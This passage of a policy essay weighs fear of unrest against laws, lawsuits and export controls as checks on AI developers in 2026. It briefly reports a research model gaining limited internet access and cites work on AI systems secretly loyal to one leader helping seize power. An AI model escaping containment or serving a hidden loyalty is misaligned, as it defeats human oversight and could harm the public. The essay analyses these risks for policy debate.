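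People do care about safety. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 Americans in which 82 percent wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety and 4 percent were opposed. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent wanted safety guardrails and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But no city gets to vote on a training run the way Monterey Park's voters could vote to ban a building in their city.

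The public learns about dangerous models largely from the companies and their staff, and information from inside the companies twice prompted calls for regulation in 2026. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects the calls for new rules in September 2026 with Anthropic's admission that "threat actors" had used its models to try to develop bioweapons. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), leading Democrats demanded restrictions in November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies.

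A developer can satisfy an angry town without addressing the risks of its models. In a hypothetical case, residents oppose a planned data centre because they fear higher electricity bills. The developer pays $100 million for the grid upgrade, the opposition fades and the town grants the permit.

The same company could also spend another month testing its next model, at a cost of $50 million. The extra month would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. An accident would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The expected savings are

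company: 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

everyone else: 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

The extra month is clearly worth it for society, but the company would spend $50 million to save itself $20 million, so it skips the tests. Nothing the town did affects this choice. A court that made the company pay for all the harm would change it, because the month would then save the company $220 million. (This assumes that the court could trace the accident to the model and that the company could pay $22 billion.)

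People who block data centres to keep their utility bills down may still slow dangerous AI training unintentionally, because training a model takes enormous computing power. If a company doubles its computing power every year, losing 20 percent of it sets the company back by about four months, time that regulators and safety researchers could use.

However, the company decides which uses of computing power to cut. Suppose it planned 100 units, 30 for training and 70 for serving customers, and opposition blocks 20 of them. It can keep all 30 for training and leave its customers with 50. That would reduce its revenue and so might limit training later, but safety tests also need computing power, and a company in a hurry might cut those first. It could also build elsewhere, or a less scrupulous rival could get ahead. Blocking a data centre is therefore a rather imprecise way to make training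 safer, though it may be better than nothing.

People who care mainly about jobs and wages have good reason to be angry about them. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that safety protocols and risk assessments are necessary but leave open who has power over AI and who gains from it. The mismatch between economic grievances and safety concerns matters to those who hope that anger about bills and jobs will also make the models safer.

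### What fear does to a company and its critics

Outsiders need companies to be open about dangers, but fear of unrest gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Suppose two developers find that their models behave dangerously in a test, and only one publishes the result. If a crowd gathers, it will be outside the company that published, and next time both companies may keep their results to themselves. A hostile press can have the same effect. A law that makes every developer report its incidents removes the advantage of staying silent.

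Fear can also make organisations cautious about the wrong things. Grant and Keohane think the World Bank, after years of criticism for funding big dams, will avoid funding any more, even where a dam would do good. A developer might similarly drop a useful medical product because it attracts protests, while keeping a riskier one that nobody has noticed.

Fear also makes it harder for companies and critics to talk. The warning that led OpenAI to lock down its offices came from its opponents at Stop AI. A company that treats every critic as a security risk may not get the next warning, and it would hear fewer useful objections from people who know its models well.

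Violence often hurts people who didn't make the decision, because a receptionist or a town clerk is much easier to reach than a chief executive with guards. Some staff may leave, possibly including those who would have raised an alarm inside the company, and those who stay may become less willing to side with outsiders. The harm to the people attacked would be reason enough to reject threats of violence, even if they made a company act more safely.

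Threats also give influence to whoever is most willing to carry them out, who may not be the people most at risk or those who know most about AI. Someone who wants a model without its safeguards can threaten a company just as effectively as someone who wants more tests. Giving in may not end the danger either, because nobody can promise a developer that everyone in an angry crowd will stop. James Brook took his shearing frame apart in 1812, and the Luddites smashed it anyway. A union, by contrast, can settle a strike and send its members back to work.

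### When lawful channels are closed

The best argument for relying on fear of unrest is that lawful pressure requires legal channels, which people sometimes lack. Workers who could not legally form a union or vote had few ways other than the threat of unrest to make an employer listen, and people who want safer AI can point to several channels in Washington that are closed to them.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). The following May, he postponed an order on AI after technology executives objected, although many of his supporters wanted regulation (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). In September, the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal,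 a Democrat, were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That month even the companies' chief executives were asking for rules, but PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry.

The political channels are slow, but they are still open. Trump signed an AI order on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing one (Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026)). Three states have passed safety laws, and dozens of cities voted on data centres in November. Americans who want better safety testing have a much harder task than those who want to block a data centre, but they still have far better political channels than a Nottingham knitter had in 1812.

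Lawful channels are closed to many people in authoritarian countries, and fear of disorder may be one of the few things their rulers respond to. But those rulers are also the most likely to arrest organisers, as the Chinese authorities did with Chen Guojiang. People abroad who have no say over American companies face a different problem. Grant and Keohane point out that elections can make a government responsive to its own citizens at the expense of everyone else. The threat of unrest doesn't fix this, because a worker in Manila whose job depends on decisions in San Francisco can neither vote nor riot there.

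### What changed developers' conduct in 2026

Governments, and one company's own failure, changed how AI developers handle their models more clearly than any crowd did.

| When | What happened | What the company changed | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | The US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models | Withdrew both models, then added safeguards | An order citing national security |
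| September | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models | Ended live internet access during frontier training | A research model had got limited internet access |
| From January | California's safety law took effect, with New York and Illinois to follow | Must publish safety plans and report incidents | State legislation |
| June and October | Florida and then eight other states sued OpenAI | Too early to tell | Alleged harm to users, especially children |

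The export controls had the quickest effect. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The company could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone days after launching them (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and the company restored global access to Fable on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

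This was discipline in the full sense, since the company changed the models themselves, but it was much weaker as public accountability. The government did not publish the order (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026)). According to S&P Global (2026), an official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the models had not seriously worried officials, and that the order grew out of a long feud over military use of Claude. If that is right, the government forced a company to add safeguards partly for reasons unrelated to safety.

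Public anger may have made the administration readier to act. Opposition to AI regulation had been central to its policy, yet Axios' *AI+ Government* describes it intervening in one company after another without clear rules. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. Republican officials had feared since at least February that AI could hurt them with voters (CTech's *Trump’s AI embrace faces backlash from his own base*). But public opinion can hardly have changed much between May, when Trump postponed one order, and June, when he signed another, so it does not explain the reversal. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials feared riots, though an unpublished order gives little evidence of motive.

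OpenAI is the clearest case of a company changing how it trains models. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

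OpenAI's eleven-day pause did not require anyone outside the company to riot, sue or vote. Five days before it began, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason for a slowdown. But saving money is a poor explanation for such a short pause that ended with stricter containment. Fear of public anger could have contributed, since a worse escape would have badly damaged OpenAI's reputation, but the model's behaviour gave the company reason enough to stop. The weakness of an internal check is that the company decides when to use it and how much to disclose.

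State laws come closest to what Bovens describes, because they oblige a company to explain itself to someone who can check the answer. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

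The penalties under these laws are small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, which is no more than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. Larger fines could fix this. A riot could cost a company far more, but it would not produce an incident report, and it is hard to see what could lead rioters to ask developers good questions.

The lawsuits are also a form of accountability, because a court can make OpenAI produce documents and answer for its conduct. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that the attorneys general accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The suits concern deaths and delusions that families could see, so lawful pressure also tends to follow visible harm. If a model could help someone make a weapon,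 families would have no loss to point to until the weapon had been used.

Anger probably did help here, since most state attorneys general are elected, as are the legislators who passed the safety laws. But California's law was in force by January 2026, before most of that year's protests over data centres, and elected officials can fear voters without fearing disorder. The federal government reportedly finished a framework for testing frontier models in August and did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Angry voters can't easily judge whether such a system is any good.

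### If the powerful need fewer people

Fear of unrest has always depended partly on how much the powerful need the people who might rebel. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove this need without anyone planning it. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperating. If machines do the work, taxes on their owners' profits fund the state, and automated systems monitor the streets, a government has less reason to care what people want.

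The outcome of unrest depends most on soldiers and police, who can refuse to suppress it. The police officer at Wyhl could refuse an order to clear the site, but a drone would presumably have followed it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help governments predict and stop unrest before it puts any real pressure on them.

In Aidt and Jensen's formula, an elite that would lose 20 by sharing power will share it if repression would lose them 25. If machines reduce the loss from repression to 10, the same elite will repress the same angry crowd.

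In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the many people whose cooperation has usually been needed to seize power. That leader might be a head of state or the head of an AI company. Their proposed safeguards include rules against AI systems helping with coups and checks for hidden loyalties, both of which depend on institutions rather than popular unrest.

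*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares a future with advanced AI to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments have less reason to invest in schools or health. It also quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

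Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers, including Oman's, built welfare states to survive credible threats of revolt. This supports the view that fear restrains the powerful, even where they barely need people's labour. Drago and Laine accept the finding but doubt that it will hold under advanced AI. They argue that rulers would still have no economic reason to look after people, could return to repression once the danger passed, and would be much better at spotting and defeating a revolt.

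The argument has gaps. AI might also make concessions easier to afford. If the elite became ten times richer, a payment that used to take a tenth of its income would take a hundredth, and the elite might pay it just to avoid trouble. Drago and Laine agree that abundance could reduce the harm, but they don't think people should rely on the generosity of someone they have no power over. They also note that Norway used its oil money well because it was already a strong democracy, so institutions built beforehand can survive a change in who pays the taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that AI progress continues without interruption. Politics or a shortage of electricity could interrupt it.

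For now, AI developers still need a great deal from other people:

- Land and permits. Towns can refuse a site, and AI does not make their consent less necessary. But a state legislature could take the decision away from them.
- Electricity. A large data centre needs a utility and usually a regulator to agree. Drago and Laine expect land and energy to keep their value, but that mostly gives power to landlords and energy companies. Ordinary residents share in it only while they can vote on permits and rates.
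- Staff. Skilled researchers can leave or raise an alarm, as some apparently did before the Axios report. Their leverage may shrink quickly, though, since the companies are also automating research.
- Investors. Companies that spend more than they earn have to keep raising money, which makes them sensitive to blocked projects and lawsuits. Grant and Keohane see little reason to think shareholders will object to profitable conduct that harms outsiders.

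So the loss of leverage is uneven. A customer-service worker whose job AI has taken can no longer threaten to strike, but she can still vote against a data centre, and so can neighbours who have never had anything to do with AI. Little of this leverage depends on unrest. Automation could also weaken lawful pressure, however. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force and elections to matter less as governments depend less on citizens.

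Drago and Laine suggest judging how far this has gone by where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies rise towards oil's share in those countries while taxes on wages fall, governments will have less reason to fear losing their citizens' cooperation. People who expect that to happen have a reason to seek binding rules while governments and companies still need their cooperation, for the same reason that the poor, in Acemoglu and Robinson's account, prefer the vote to a single payment.
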